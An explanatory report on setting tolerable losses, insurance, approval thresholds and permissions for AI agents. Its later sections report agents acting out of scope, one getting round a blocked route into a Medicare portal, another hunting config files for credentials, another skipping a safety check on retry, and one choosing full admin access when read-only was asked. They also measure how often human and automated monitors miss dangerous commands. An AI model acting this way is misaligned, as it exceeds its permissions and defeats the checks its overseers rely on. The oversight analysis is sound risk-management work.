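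The first result in the table comes from 25,000 simulated tasks. A single price for every customer missed the expected loss by $17,700 on average, while a price based on the trace missed it by $569. The simulator generated each task's action scores from a hidden probability of failure, which the method then estimated from those scores. Much of the accuracy therefore came from the simulator's design, and real logs are likely to be less informative.

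In the audit, a second expert reviewed labels that were already filled in and changed five of the 300. People tend to accept a suggested answer, so this is weaker evidence than two experts labelling the traces independently. In the reviewed file, the reasoning behind the loss is marked as fully sound in 53.7% of cases and partly sound in the rest. Xu and colleagues accept that the audit doesn't confirm the size of the losses.

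The prediction test used 5,000 real coding logs to measure how well the method predicted which tasks would fail. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The method scored 0.637, and a model trained on the sequence of tool calls scored 0.676. Xu and colleagues prefer their own method because a customer or a claims adjuster can inspect the reasons for a score. R alone scored 0.548. Converting R into a probability doesn't change the order of the runs, so the method's score must draw on more than R. The test also measures the prediction of failed tasks rather than losses, which is the same problem benchmarks have.

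Xu and colleagues calculated what would have happened in 1,000 real coding logs if someone had intervened whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost of intervening. CVaR95 would have fallen by 72%, to $3,069, with intervention in 18.8% of runs. Stopping every action of a dangerous type, such as deletion, would have required intervention in 25.7% of runs and left CVaR95 at $5,018. These figures depend on an assumption about how much of the loss an intervention would have prevented. Both rules share that assumption, so the comparison between them is more credible than the 72%.

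### Test scores in place of claims data

Insurers normally estimate losses from past claims. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers can use test scores instead until enough claims exist. Several of them work for insurers, and Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which was founded to insure AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

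Their pricing formula multiplies the severity of an incident by its probability per use and by the amount of use. It then adjusts for the system's design, the sector and the risk of losses that hit many customers at once. The formula is close to the four-number estimate, but it includes the chance of catching an error in the adjustment for design.

Trout and colleagues suggest estimating severity from the cost of similar mistakes by people and the results of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm. They would estimate probability by having the insurer run the agent on realistic versions of its work and count the failures. They call public benchmarks "blunt instruments" and consider them less useful for pricing a particular system.

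Such tests measure the system a customer runs. Two agents built on the same model can fail at very different rates, and an industry average would not show the difference.

Claims records also become outdated because models change faster than losses accumulate. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy and about 500-fold in three years, so a three-year claims record would mostly describe agents doing much shorter tasks. Xu and colleagues' method has the same problem because it needs many comparable traces. They suggest reassessing the risk after any major model upgrade.

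Test scores also go out of date, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to repeat the tests, for example every quarter. Li adds that agents are nondeterministic. The same request can lead to different actions, so one run without mistakes proves little.

Test scores are useful for estimating how often agents make common errors, but much less useful for rare ones. A few thousand realistic runs can measure a 1% error rate, but not a rate of one wiped database in 200,000 jobs. Trout and colleagues hope that red teaming will show how large a loss could get, but testers may miss something, so the worst result they achieve is only a minimum for the worst possible loss. There are also too few claims so far to check on any scale whether agents with better scores cause smaller losses.

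The cost of a given mistake probably changes more slowly than the error rate. A wrong $200 refund costs $200 whichever model issued it. An organisation can therefore keep its cost estimates from year to year and remeasure the error rate whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the tools.

### Incidents compared with usage

Trout and colleagues also tried to estimate whether AI is becoming safer per use, as road-safety researchers do when they compare deaths with miles driven. Their incident index averages four series: public reports in the AI Incident Database, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits. Their usage index averages the number of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text models process, and companies' spending on models, which has double weight.

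From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and usage by roughly 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80% over the period. The ratio was also recalculated without each series and each pair of series, to check whether one source was responsible for the fall. It fell in 44 of the 45 versions.

The result is less useful than this consistency suggests. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the index has only three yearly points, lacks some data for 2023 and mixes actual harm with misuse that a company prevented and allegations in lawsuits. The incident database depends on media coverage, and they suspect that it misses a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would exaggerate the improvement. The company disclosures include banned accounts and reports of child abuse material, and their totals rise when a company spends more on detection,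 which would make the improvement look smaller.

The usage index also has problems because it consists mainly of consumer activity and because newer models inflate one of its series by processing far more text for each answer. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation actions per message fell by just 12.5% between 2024 and 2025.

A company can't use the index as its error rate, because few of the incidents involve an agent making a mistake at work. Even if the 80% fall is accurate, total incidents rose to nearly four times their 2023 level. An organisation that expands its use of agents as fast as the market could lose more even as its agents become more reliable. The index also doesn't measure the size of losses, and Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe.

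### Surveys and incident counts

The share of companies that report trouble with agents depends heavily on what the survey asks. The highest figure comes from a survey of 1,754 senior leaders in 25 countries by the accountancy firm EY and the consultancy Oxford Economics. It found that 99% of organisations had experienced a problem or near miss with an agent, according to GameBusiness.jp's *AIエージェントの問題やニアミス、99％の組織が経験* (2026). A near miss may cost nothing, so this figure is a poor measure of losses.

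The EY survey is more informative about the chance of catching a mistake. *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 41% of respondents said agents could make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery in place for most or all of their agents.

A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes computer security, comes closer to measuring losses. It found that 65% of organisations had an agent-related incident in the previous 12 months (TechIntelPro, *Cloud Security Alliance Survey*, 2026). Of those, 61% reported data exposure, 43% disruption and 35% a financial loss (The Paypers, *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*). About 23% of all respondents therefore reported a financial loss.

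Even this survey doesn't give an error rate per action. If incidents happened at random and at the same average rate in every organisation, a 65% chance of at least one would imply about one incident per organisation per year. That is one error in 100,000 actions if the typical respondent's agents take 100,000 actions a year, and one in ten million if they take ten million. A company would need to know how many actions the respondents' agents took to apply the figure to itself.

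Other surveys asked whether agents had exceeded their limits. Among organisations surveyed for Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 53% said yes. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, commissioned that study. The research firm EMA put the share at 65%, according to Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026). Of EMA's respondents, 91% worked in technology and 71% worked for organisations headquartered in North America. TechInformed notes that EMA doesn't break the impacts down by type or severity.

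Some larger figures cover every kind of AI. IBM commissioned a survey of 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Four in five said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*). IT Brief New Zealand reported a survey of 300 decision-makers, 86% of whom had investigated an AI-related security or operational incident in the past 12 months. Both figures can include wrong answers from chatbots and attacks by outsiders.

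A count of individual cases avoids some of this ambiguity. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data-security software, so it has a reason to publicise such cases, but the list can still help an organisation identify the kinds of damage to plan for. It can't be used to estimate p, because nobody knows how many actions agents took in total.

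## How much loss to accept and how much to keep uninsured

A company that expects its agents' mistakes to cost $20,000 a year could pay for more checks, insure part of the loss or leave things as they are. The right choice depends on what each further reduction would cost and how large a loss the company could survive, as well as on the expected loss.

### Appetite, tolerance and capacity

Risk capacity is the most an organisation could lose and still meet its obligations. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, defines the term for banks and insurers in its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). Under that definition, capacity is the maximum risk an institution can take with its current resources before it breaches constraints such as capital rules and its duties to customers. Risk appetite is the amount and type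 of risk it is willing to take within that capacity. For example, a company that could find $1m in an emergency might choose to put only $250,000 of it at risk.

Risk tolerance is a less settled term, and the Financial Stability Board avoids it because its meaning varies slightly between authors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) treats tolerance as the specific application of a risk appetite. In one example, a retailer's leaders state that disruption to customer websites must be minimal, and the tolerance lets regional managers accept outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of customers. A five-hour outage is clearly over that limit, which people could dispute if the only rule were that disruption must be "minimal".

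An organisation chooses its risk appetite and tolerance, but its finances determine its risk capacity, which is how much it can afford to lose. A board can't increase that capacity by announcing a greater appetite for AI. The tolerable loss from agents is a risk tolerance expressed in money, and its limit for a single incident has to stay below capacity.

### Why the best level of loss is above zero

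Each further dollar spent on preventing loss usually prevents less than the one before, because an organisation can start with the errors that are frequent and cheap to fix. It should stop spending when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of loss. Some loss normally remains at that point.

Without any check, the invented shop's agent would make 200 wrong refunds a year at $50 each, or $10,000 in total. Suppose an automatic check costs $1,000 a year and stops 160 of them, saving $8,000. Paying someone 50 cents to review each of the 20,000 requests would then cost $10,000 and save at most the remaining $2,000, so the shop does better to accept the other 40 wrong refunds. It might still pay $250 for a review of the 500 largest requests, if that stopped more than $250 of wrong refunds.

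The argument is familiar in the payments business. McKenzie, in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, points out that preventing fraud also costs sales, because honest customers abandon a purchase when the seller asks for more details or insists on a phone call. How much fraud a business should accept therefore depends on its profit margin. If m is the margin on an order and q is the chance that the order is fraudulent, the expected profit per dollar of sales is:

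(1 − q) × m − q × (1 − m) = m − q

The seller earns the margin on an honest order and loses the cost of the goods on a fraudulent one. Ignoring fees for disputed payments, it should accept any order whose chance of fraud is below its margin. A software company with a 90% margin could accept very doubtful orders, while a shop that makes 5% on games consoles should refuse an order with a 6% chance of fraud. McKenzie describes sellers of digital goods tolerating far more fraud than sellers of expensive hardware.

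The same reasoning gives a break-even error rate for an agent. If a correct action is worth $2 and an error costs $50, the agent pays for itself as long as it gets fewer than about 3.8% of its actions wrong. If an error costs $10,000, the break-even rate falls to 0.02%.

Card fraud rates show that a mature industry settles at a loss rate above zero. Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026) put worldwide losses in 2024 at 6.43 cents per $100 of card volume, down from 6.58 cents the year before. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) put fraud in the European Economic Area in 2024 at 3.3 cents per €100 of card payments. AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot* gives a higher figure for Australia in the 2025 financial year, 7.18 cents per A$100. The three sources measure slightly different things, but all report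 losses below 0.1%.

At least some of this fraud is avoidable. The EBA and ECB found lower fraud rates on card payments that used strong authentication, which requires two separate proofs of identity. Only 40% of electronic card payments used it in 2024, partly because the rules let shoppers make contactless payments without it. Regulators and banks have accepted some extra fraud in return for quicker payments. They may not have chosen the best trade-off, particularly as the banks don't bear all of the losses.

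### Error budgets

Software engineers routinely apply the same argument through error budgets. *Understanding error budget overspend* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) describes an error budget as the downtime a service can have in a given period while still meeting its reliability target. A service with a target of 99.9% availability can be down for 43.2 of the 43,200 minutes in 30 days.

Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter from the company's book on running large services, explains why engineers don't aim for 100% reliability. One step up in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the step before it. In the chapter's example, a service has $1m in revenue. Raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would recover 0.09% of that revenue, or $900, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than $900.

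Google also argues that users rarely notice the last fraction of a per cent of reliability, because their own internet connections fail more often than the service does. This doesn't apply to agents' mistakes, because a supplier who receives the wrong payment will notice it however unreliable its other customers are.

An error budget also settles a recurring dispute between developers, who want to release new features quickly, and reliability engineers, who want fewer changes because changes cause failures. At Google, product managers set the target and a monitoring system measures performance against it. Developers can keep releasing until the budget runs out, and must then wait for the service to recover.

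Google treats a service's reliability target as both a minimum and a maximum, since a service that greatly exceeds its target has probably given up features to do so. Similarly, an organisation that budgets for $2,000 of wrong refunds a year and loses only $100 may be paying people to approve refunds that it could safely leave to its AI agents.

### The 37% rule and its exceptions

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, put the stopping point into a formula. L is the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one. The attempt succeeds with probability v under the existing protection, so the expected loss is v × L. Spending a further amount z lowers the probability of success from v to S(z, v):

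Net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The net benefit is greatest when one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. To find that point, an organisation has to know how quickly spending reduces the probability, and Gordon and Loeb tried two families of functions. The first is:

S(z, v) = v ÷ (αz + 1)^β

The constants α and β describe how productive the spending is. Suppose L is $400,000, v is 1, α is 0.00001 and β is 1. The first $100,000 of spending reduces the expected loss from $400,000 to $200,000. A second $100,000 would reduce it by only $66,667. The best amount to spend is $100,000, or 25% of the original expected loss, and the company still expects to lose $200,000.

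For both families, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The best amount is often much lower. The limit applies to spending on top of the protection an organisation already has, and it assumes that the new controls have no fixed costs.

With their second family, S(z, v) = v^(αz+1), and the same α and L, the best spending is zero when v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. The information is already safe in the first case and too expensive to protect in the second. For an agent, the second case might be a task it gets wrong so often that no affordable check would help. An organisation can then take the task away from the agent, an option that the formula leaves out.

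*Investing in Cybersecurity* credits the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov with extending the 37% limit to many other functions, but acknowledges that it fails in some cases. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed functions that satisfy all the original conditions but justify spending almost 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one condition, on how smoothly the probability falls, brings the figure close to 100%.

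Willemson started from threats that a fixed sum can eliminate. If an organisation expects to lose $10,000 and a $9,000 control would prevent the loss, it should buy the control. Willemson also notes that Kjell Hausken had already found exceptions to Gordon and Loeb's limit using functions of a different shape, and sees no reason to assume that their two families of functions describe any real threat.

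Attackers who respond to defences also raise the amount worth spending on protection. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), a defender facing such an attacker may rationally spend as much as the whole potential loss. This matters more for an agent that looks for a way around a blocked route, as OpenAI's did before it entered the Medicare portal, than for one that makes an ordinary mistake, such as misreading an invoice, and isn't trying to get past the check.

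The 37% rule is therefore most useful as a warning against spending nearly as much on protection as the loss would cost. Many controls on agents, such as a backup system or an approval queue, are bought whole rather than in small increments, so an organisation should compare the price of each directly with the saving.

### Losses too large to average

Gordon and Loeb assume the organisation is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average result. They exclude catastrophic losses because this assumption is unrealistic for losses that large, and they expect a more cautious organisation to spend more.

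A firm that can absorb a $1m loss might use an agent that has a 0.6% chance each year of causing a $3m loss, an average of $18,000 a year. If the agent saves more than $18,000 a year, the firm gains on average by using it. But the chance of at least one such loss over ten years is 5.8%. If that loss closes the firm in the fourth year, the firm never collects the savings from the remaining six, so later gains can't make up for the loss as the average implies.

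Using more agents increases the risk of a large loss. Ten such agents that fail independently have a 5.8% chance of causing at least one $3m loss in a year. If they all run on the same model, they may fail together.

The remedy is to set a ceiling first by ruling out any arrangement in which one incident could cost more than the organisation can absorb, and then to compare the average costs of the rest. The organisation needs something that limits the size of a loss, because a low probability doesn't make a $3m loss any smaller. No ceiling covers every conceivable disaster, so the organisation also has to test what would happen if its main safeguard failed.

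### Losses that fall on other people

The marginal argument assumes that whoever chooses the level of loss also pays for it. This is often untrue in payments. The EBA and ECB report that users of payment services bore 38% of the losses from card fraud in 2024 and about 85% of those from fraudulent credit transfers. For cards, the users' share was as low as 12% in some countries and above 87% in others.

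If a bank bears only 15 cents of each dollar lost to fraud, it has a financial reason to stop spending more on prevention once another dollar spent would save it less than a dollar of its own money. At that point, another dollar would still prevent about $6.67 of fraud, so controls can lose the bank money even when they save everyone together much more than they cost. McKenzie warns that companies can in this way spend "other people's risk budgets" for their own benefit, and sees a role for regulation where they do.

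An organisation running agents can underestimate the loss from a mistake by counting only what it refunds. If its agent overcharges 1,000 customers by $20 each and only 100 of them notice, the organisation refunds $2,000. The other customers have lost $18,000, which doesn't appear in its accounts as a loss. The organisation should count the full $20,000 when deciding how much to spend on checks, and it should repay everyone without waiting for complaints. The Financial Stability Board likewise expects institutions to consider customers' interests when they set their risk appetite and limits.

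Repayment answers the objection for small sums of money, but not for harms that people wouldn't accept in return for compensation. If an agent discloses a patient's medical record, for example, the patient may not consider any payment adequate. A company that counts the full loss is also at a disadvantage against competitors that leave their customers to bear it, so good intentions are unlikely to be enough without liability rules.

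### Harms that resist pricing

Some harms have no reliable price even for the organisation that causes them. Google gives the example of a contacts app in which one fault stops profile pictures from loading and another shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. Both could produce the same number of errors, so a budget that counted only errors would treat them alike. But the second could destroy users' trust, and Google would consider shutting down the whole service while engineers fixed it.

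For some services, any failure may be unacceptable. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, an extract from Google's account of its methods, calls 100% the wrong reliability target for basically everything except pacemakers and anti-lock brakes.

An organisation can keep such harms out of the budget and set a separate limit for them. Quinn and colleagues describe a university that accepts the loss or theft of up to 10% of students' laptops, because preventing the losses would probably cost more than the laptops. It accepts this only if the laptops hold no sensitive university data, because its leaders are unwilling to lose any.

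Prohibitions also have a downside, because the students can't work on the sensitive data from their own machines. Nor does a limit of zero reduce the probability of a loss to zero. An agent that can read medical records has some chance of disclosing one, even if the policy forbids it. An organisation that refuses to accept any disclosure has to keep the records out of the agent's reach.

### Budgets as an excuse for carelessness

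A team that knows it is allowed to lose $2,000 a year might stop worrying about the first $2,000. Engineers address this by attaching consequences to overspending. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) requires a team that has overspent its error budget for the previous four weeks to halt all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes.

Even when the budget isn't exhausted, the team must investigate any single incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget and give at least one fix the highest priority. With a million requests in four weeks and a target of 99.9%, the budget is 1,000 errors, so an incident with more than 200 would trigger an investigation. Thurgood presents the halt as permission to focus on reliability rather than as a punishment, which should make teams less likely to hide errors.

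This arrangement depends on authority and measurement. Google acknowledges that error budgets work only if the reliability engineers can stop a launch. For agents, someone must be able to suspend a permission even when the department that benefits from it objects.

Failures are harder to measure for agents than for websites. Monitoring software can detect an outage within minutes, but a wrong refund may go unnoticed for months, and until someone discovers it, the organisation thinks it has more of its budget left than it does. The organisation therefore has to review a random sample of its agents' actions instead of relying on complaints.

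### Reducing a loss, preventing it or insuring it

*Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, by Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker (1972), distinguishes two ways an organisation can deal with a loss besides buying insurance. Self-protection makes the loss less likely, as when an employee approves each database job before it runs. Self-insurance makes the loss smaller, as a backup does. The second term is confusing because many companies use it to mean setting money aside to pay for losses.

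Backups and insurance both reduce what a mistake costs the organisation, so an organisation with good backups needs less insurance. Approval steps make mistakes less likely but don't reduce the cost of those that still happen. They can therefore complement insurance, provided that the insurer lowers the premium for organisations that take more care. If the insurer can't observe that care, an insured organisation has less reason to take it.

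*Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (Kenneth Arrow, 1963) shows that if an insurer charges the expected payout plus a percentage, the best policy for a risk-averse buyer has a deductible. The buyer bears losses up to that amount, and the insurer pays the rest of any larger loss. Risk-averse here means that each further dollar lost hurts more than the one before.

Two policies that cost the same illustrate the reasoning. One reimburses the invented shop's $2,000 a year of wrong refunds. The other pays $200,000 towards the $300,000 loss if the agent wipes the order database, which has a 1% chance of happening each year, so the expected payout is also $2,000 a year. If the premium is 1.6 times the expected payout, each policy costs $3,200 a year.

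Under the first policy, the shop pays $3,200 to get back about $2,000 every year and remains exposed to the $300,000 loss. Under the second, it bears $100,000 of that loss. Shifting the insurer's payments from small losses to large ones costs nothing extra and helps the shop more, so it should keep shifting them until the policy covers only the top of the largest losses.

Without a loading, Arrow's buyer would insure everything. The best deductible rises as the loading rises. A strictly risk-neutral company would never pay a loading, because the insurance would cost it more on average than it returned. A company buys a policy because it can't comfortably absorb the largest losses. Deductibles also spare the insurer the cost of handling hundreds of $50 claims and keep some of the customer's money at stake.

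### Choosing a retention

The firm that can absorb $1m can use these ideas to decide whether to run its agent. The agent saves $60,000 a year and has a 0.6% yearly chance of causing the $3m loss, which in this case comes from destroyed data. The firm could:

- run the agent without further protection;
- pay $2,000 a year for a check that halves the chance of the loss;
- pay $5,000 a year for separate backups that the agent can't reach, which cut the loss to $100,000;
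- insure the part of the loss above a retention, at a premium of 1.6 times the insurer's expected payout.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost | Expected loss the firm pays | Average yearly gain | Largest loss the firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $0 | $18,000 | $42,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Check that halves the chance | $2,000 | $9,000 | $49,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Separate backups | $5,000 | $600 | $54,400 | $100,000 |
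| Insurance, $100,000 retention | $27,840 | $600 | $31,560 | $100,000 |
| Insurance, $1m retention | $19,200 | $6,000 | $34,800 | $1,000,000 |

The check improves the average, but the firm can't rely on it alone because a $3m loss would still ruin it. The firm's largest loss would be the same with either backups or insurance with a $100,000 retention. Backups are better by $22,840 a year, mainly because they reduce the loss itself, while the insurer has to charge for the full $2.9m it might pay.

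The 37% rule doesn't apply to the backups because the firm can't buy them a little at a time. They cost 28% of the original $18,000 expected loss, which is within the rule's limit, but they would still be worth buying at $15,000, or 83%, because they reduce that loss by $17,400.

Backups are also less sensitive to a bad estimate of the yearly chance. If the true figure is 2% rather than 0.6%, the backups still leave an average gain of $53,000. An insurer that assumed 2% would charge $92,800 for the policy with the $100,000 retention, which is more than the agent saves.

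The main weakness of this option is that the backups might fail. If they fail in one incident out of ten, the firm again has a 0.06% yearly chance of a $3m loss. It could insure against that as well. An insurer that trusted the backups and priced on the same basis would charge $2,784 for cover above $100,000, which would leave the firm with a gain of $51,616. Regularly testing whether the backups can be restored would probably be cheaper, and the insurer might require it anyway.

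Backups would not help if the $3m loss came from disclosed customer records. The firm would then have to limit how many records the agent can access, buy insurance or stop using the agent. If it buys insurance, it has to choose a retention, the part of each loss it pays itself. Each extra $100,000 of retention improves the firm's average result by $360 a year, so moving from $100,000 to $1m improves it by $3,240 a year.

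That is a small reward for taking on another $900,000 of loss in a bad year. A $1m retention would also use up the firm's whole capacity to absorb losses, leaving nothing for a fire or the failure of a major customer in the same year. Arrow's argument supports keeping small losses, but not every loss the firm could barely survive. A retention near $100,000 seems sensible here, although a firm with larger reserves or a more expensive policy should keep more. This assumes the policy covers the loss.

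### The two numbers and who sets them

The tolerable loss has two parts because an organisation has to work them out differently. The expected yearly amount is the loss that remains when further controls would cost more than they save, counting customers' losses in full. The ceiling for one incident depends on how much the organisation can afford to lose, what else might go wrong in the same year and what it owes to others. The firm with the backups might set the yearly amount at $5,000 for all of its agent's mistakes, most of them small, and the ceiling at $100,000.

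The board should approve the ceiling, because a larger loss could threaten the whole organisation. The Financial Stability Board similarly recommends that a financial institution's chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer develop a statement of risk appetite with the board, which approves it. The three officers then translate it into limits for each part of the business. These principles are mainly for very large banks, but a smaller company can do the same with fewer people. A shop owner might set both numbers after asking the accountant how much cash the business could spare.

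The manager who receives the agent's savings and pays for its errors can reasonably propose the yearly amount, because they can compare the cost of a check with what it saves. The same manager shouldn't set the ceiling or be the only person measuring the losses. A department that gains $60,000 a year from an agent has an incentive to consider a $3m loss unlikely, and it wouldn't bear most of that loss.

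Sometimes neither controls nor insurance can bring an agent's possible loss within the limit. Quinn and colleagues would then have the people who run the system take the problem back to the managers responsible for the tolerance. Those managers can revise the limit, within the appetite senior leaders have set, or require stronger controls. If no affordable control is good enough, the organisation has to avoid the risk, which may mean redesigning the system or not giving the agent that task.

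## Setting an agent's permissions from a loss limit

An organisation that has chosen its tolerable loss has to turn it into permissions. It can use the yearly amount to help decide which actions are worth checking, and the ceiling for one incident to set how much the agent may do before somebody could stop it.

### When a review is worth its cost

Having a person approve an action pays off if the review prevents more loss, on average, than it costs:

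p × c × a > k

As in the estimate of expected loss, p is the error rate and c the catch rate. The amount at stake is a, and k is the cost of the review.

Suppose an agent gets 0.4% of refunds wrong and a reviewer catches 90% of the errors. Each review takes two minutes of an employee's time at $45 an hour, so it costs $1.50. On average the review saves 0.4% × 90%, or 0.36%, of the refund, which exceeds $1.50 only for refunds above about $417. The agent can issue smaller refunds by itself and should ask for approval of larger ones.

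The amount at stake is what the organisation would lose, which may be more or less than the payment. If customers return half of the money they receive by mistake, the threshold doubles to about $833. A $100 order for the wrong part can cost $5,000 if it stops a production line.

Reviewers also refuse some correct refunds. If they refuse 1% of them and each refusal costs $20 in lost goodwill, a review costs about 20 cents more and the threshold rises to $472. The agent's error rate may also vary with the size of the refund. If it gets 2% of refunds above $300 wrong because those cases are more complicated, every refund above that amount is worth reviewing.

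Even with a sensible threshold, the yearly loss can exceed the organisation's limit. Unreviewed refunds average $50 and have an expected loss of 20 cents each, so 30,000 of them cost $6,000 a year. If the limit is $5,000, the organisation could stop the agent at 25,000 refunds or look for a cheaper check. Sending more of the small refunds to a person would also reduce the loss, but it would cost more than it saved.

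An organisation that can't lose more than $20,000 in one incident shouldn't let its agent make a $50,000 payment, even with a reviewer's approval, because every reviewer misses some errors.

### How many errors approvers catch

A catch rate of 90% is probably optimistic. The best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That doesn't prove users are careless, since most of the commands are harmless.

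Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. This rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which an AI model judges each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

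These catch rates change the refund threshold a great deal, if the error rate stays at 0.4% and a review still costs $1.50.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Review pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer (assumed) | 90% | $417 |
| Testers early in a session | About 17% | $2,206 |
| Testers on average | 13.6% | $2,757 |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | About 5% | $7,500 |

A higher threshold in this table means that the review isn't worth its cost, not that a $2,000 refund is any safer. The organisation therefore needs a better check or a lower cap on what the agent can pay.

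The study has weaknesses. Anthropic sells the product and was arguing for making the automated check the product's default. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command would have had no consequences for them, and an accountant approving real payments may well be more careful. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect from anybody answering the same question dozens of times.

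Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so some of the difference may come from differences between the users who chose each one.

People review some requests more carefully than others. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. Some of these users presumably prefer another approach, but they are evidently reading the plans. An organisation may therefore get a more careful review by asking a manager to approve refunds for all 40 customers on a delayed delivery at once than by sending 40 separate requests.

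An automated check can cover the small actions that aren't worth a person's time to review. If it costs one cent and catches 89% of errors, it pays for itself on any refund above about $3. However, the 89% figure comes from obviously dangerous commands, and the check may catch a smaller share of wrong refunds because they usually look like correct ones.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a worse result for an earlier version of the check, which missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real work. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it delete the work's history. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the check when the stakes are high.

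Agents can also act faster than people can approve their actions. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports that the insurance broker Lockton warned in November 2026 that human safeguards were becoming less effective and that autonomous transactions could change how insurers assess and price the risk. At two minutes per review, one person can check 30 actions an hour, so an agent that takes 200 an hour would need seven full-time reviewers. An organisation with only one reviewer has to slow the agent down or let most of its actions through unreviewed.

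### How fast an agent may act

The ceiling for one incident limits the agent's speed. If C is the ceiling, a the amount at risk in each action and T the time needed to detect a fault and stop the agent, then:

Maximum rate = C ÷ (a × T)

If the loss limit is $20,000, each action puts $200 at risk, and it takes 30 minutes to detect a problem and stop the agent, the agent may take up to 200 actions an hour. At that rate, it would take 100 actions before anyone stopped it, and if all of them were wrong, the loss would just reach the limit.

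Although the usual error rate is 0.4%, the ceiling is based on every action being wrong because it exists for incidents in which the errors share a cause. If somebody uploads the wrong refund policy, for example, the agent may get every refund wrong from then on.

T includes the time it takes to notice the problem, to reach someone with the authority to stop the agent, and for any actions still going out from a queue to finish. If the organisation learns of errors only when customers complain two days later, the formula allows about two actions an hour. If it cuts the time from 30 minutes to 15, the agent can take 400 an hour. Spending money on monitoring therefore lets an agent do more work under the same ceiling.

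The agent should be limited to 100 actions in any 30 minutes. Under a limit of 200 an hour, it could take all 200 in the first ten minutes and lose $40,000 before anyone noticed. The software has to count over a rolling window, because a counter that resets on the half-hour would allow 100 actions just before the reset and 100 just after.

The rate limit also depends on the approval threshold. If the agent may issue refunds of up to $417 without approval, each refund puts more money at risk and the limit falls to about 96 an hour. Capping total refunds at $20,000 in any 30 minutes avoids this problem, because the agent can then issue many small refunds or a few large ones.

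### Adding up the limits

A cap on each action doesn't limit the total loss, and separate totals for losses that can happen together may add up to more than the organisation's single loss limit. If an agent can issue refunds, store credit and replacement goods, each up to $20,000 in any 30 minutes, one misread policy could cost $60,000. Ten copies of an agent with a $20,000 limit each could lose $200,000 if they all made the same mistake. Everything that could fail in the same incident should therefore count towards one total.

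The approval threshold needs a running total too. An agent can get a $900 refund past a $417 threshold by issuing three refunds of $300. It may do this without intending to evade the rule, by breaking a refused task into smaller steps. Adding up refunds to the same customer over, say, a month would send the second $300 refund to a reviewer.

Some losses build up too slowly for a 30-minute limit to stop them. A fault that affects one refund in 50 may stay within that limit for months. The organisation has to find such errors by sampling, and should compare the estimated loss so far with the amount it tolerates per year. If most of that amount has been used up by April, somebody needs to reduce the agent's permissions or agree to a larger loss.

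### Credentials as narrow as the permission

A credential is the key, password or token that a program presents to show that it may use a service. If a refund agent's credential also allows bank transfers of any size, the agent's real loss limit is the bank balance, even if its instructions set a lower limit.

Agents sometimes use access nobody meant them to have. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent met a login error during a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. In another, a deployment failed a safety check and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Anthropic also describes asking Claude to arrange read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and an automated check blocked it.

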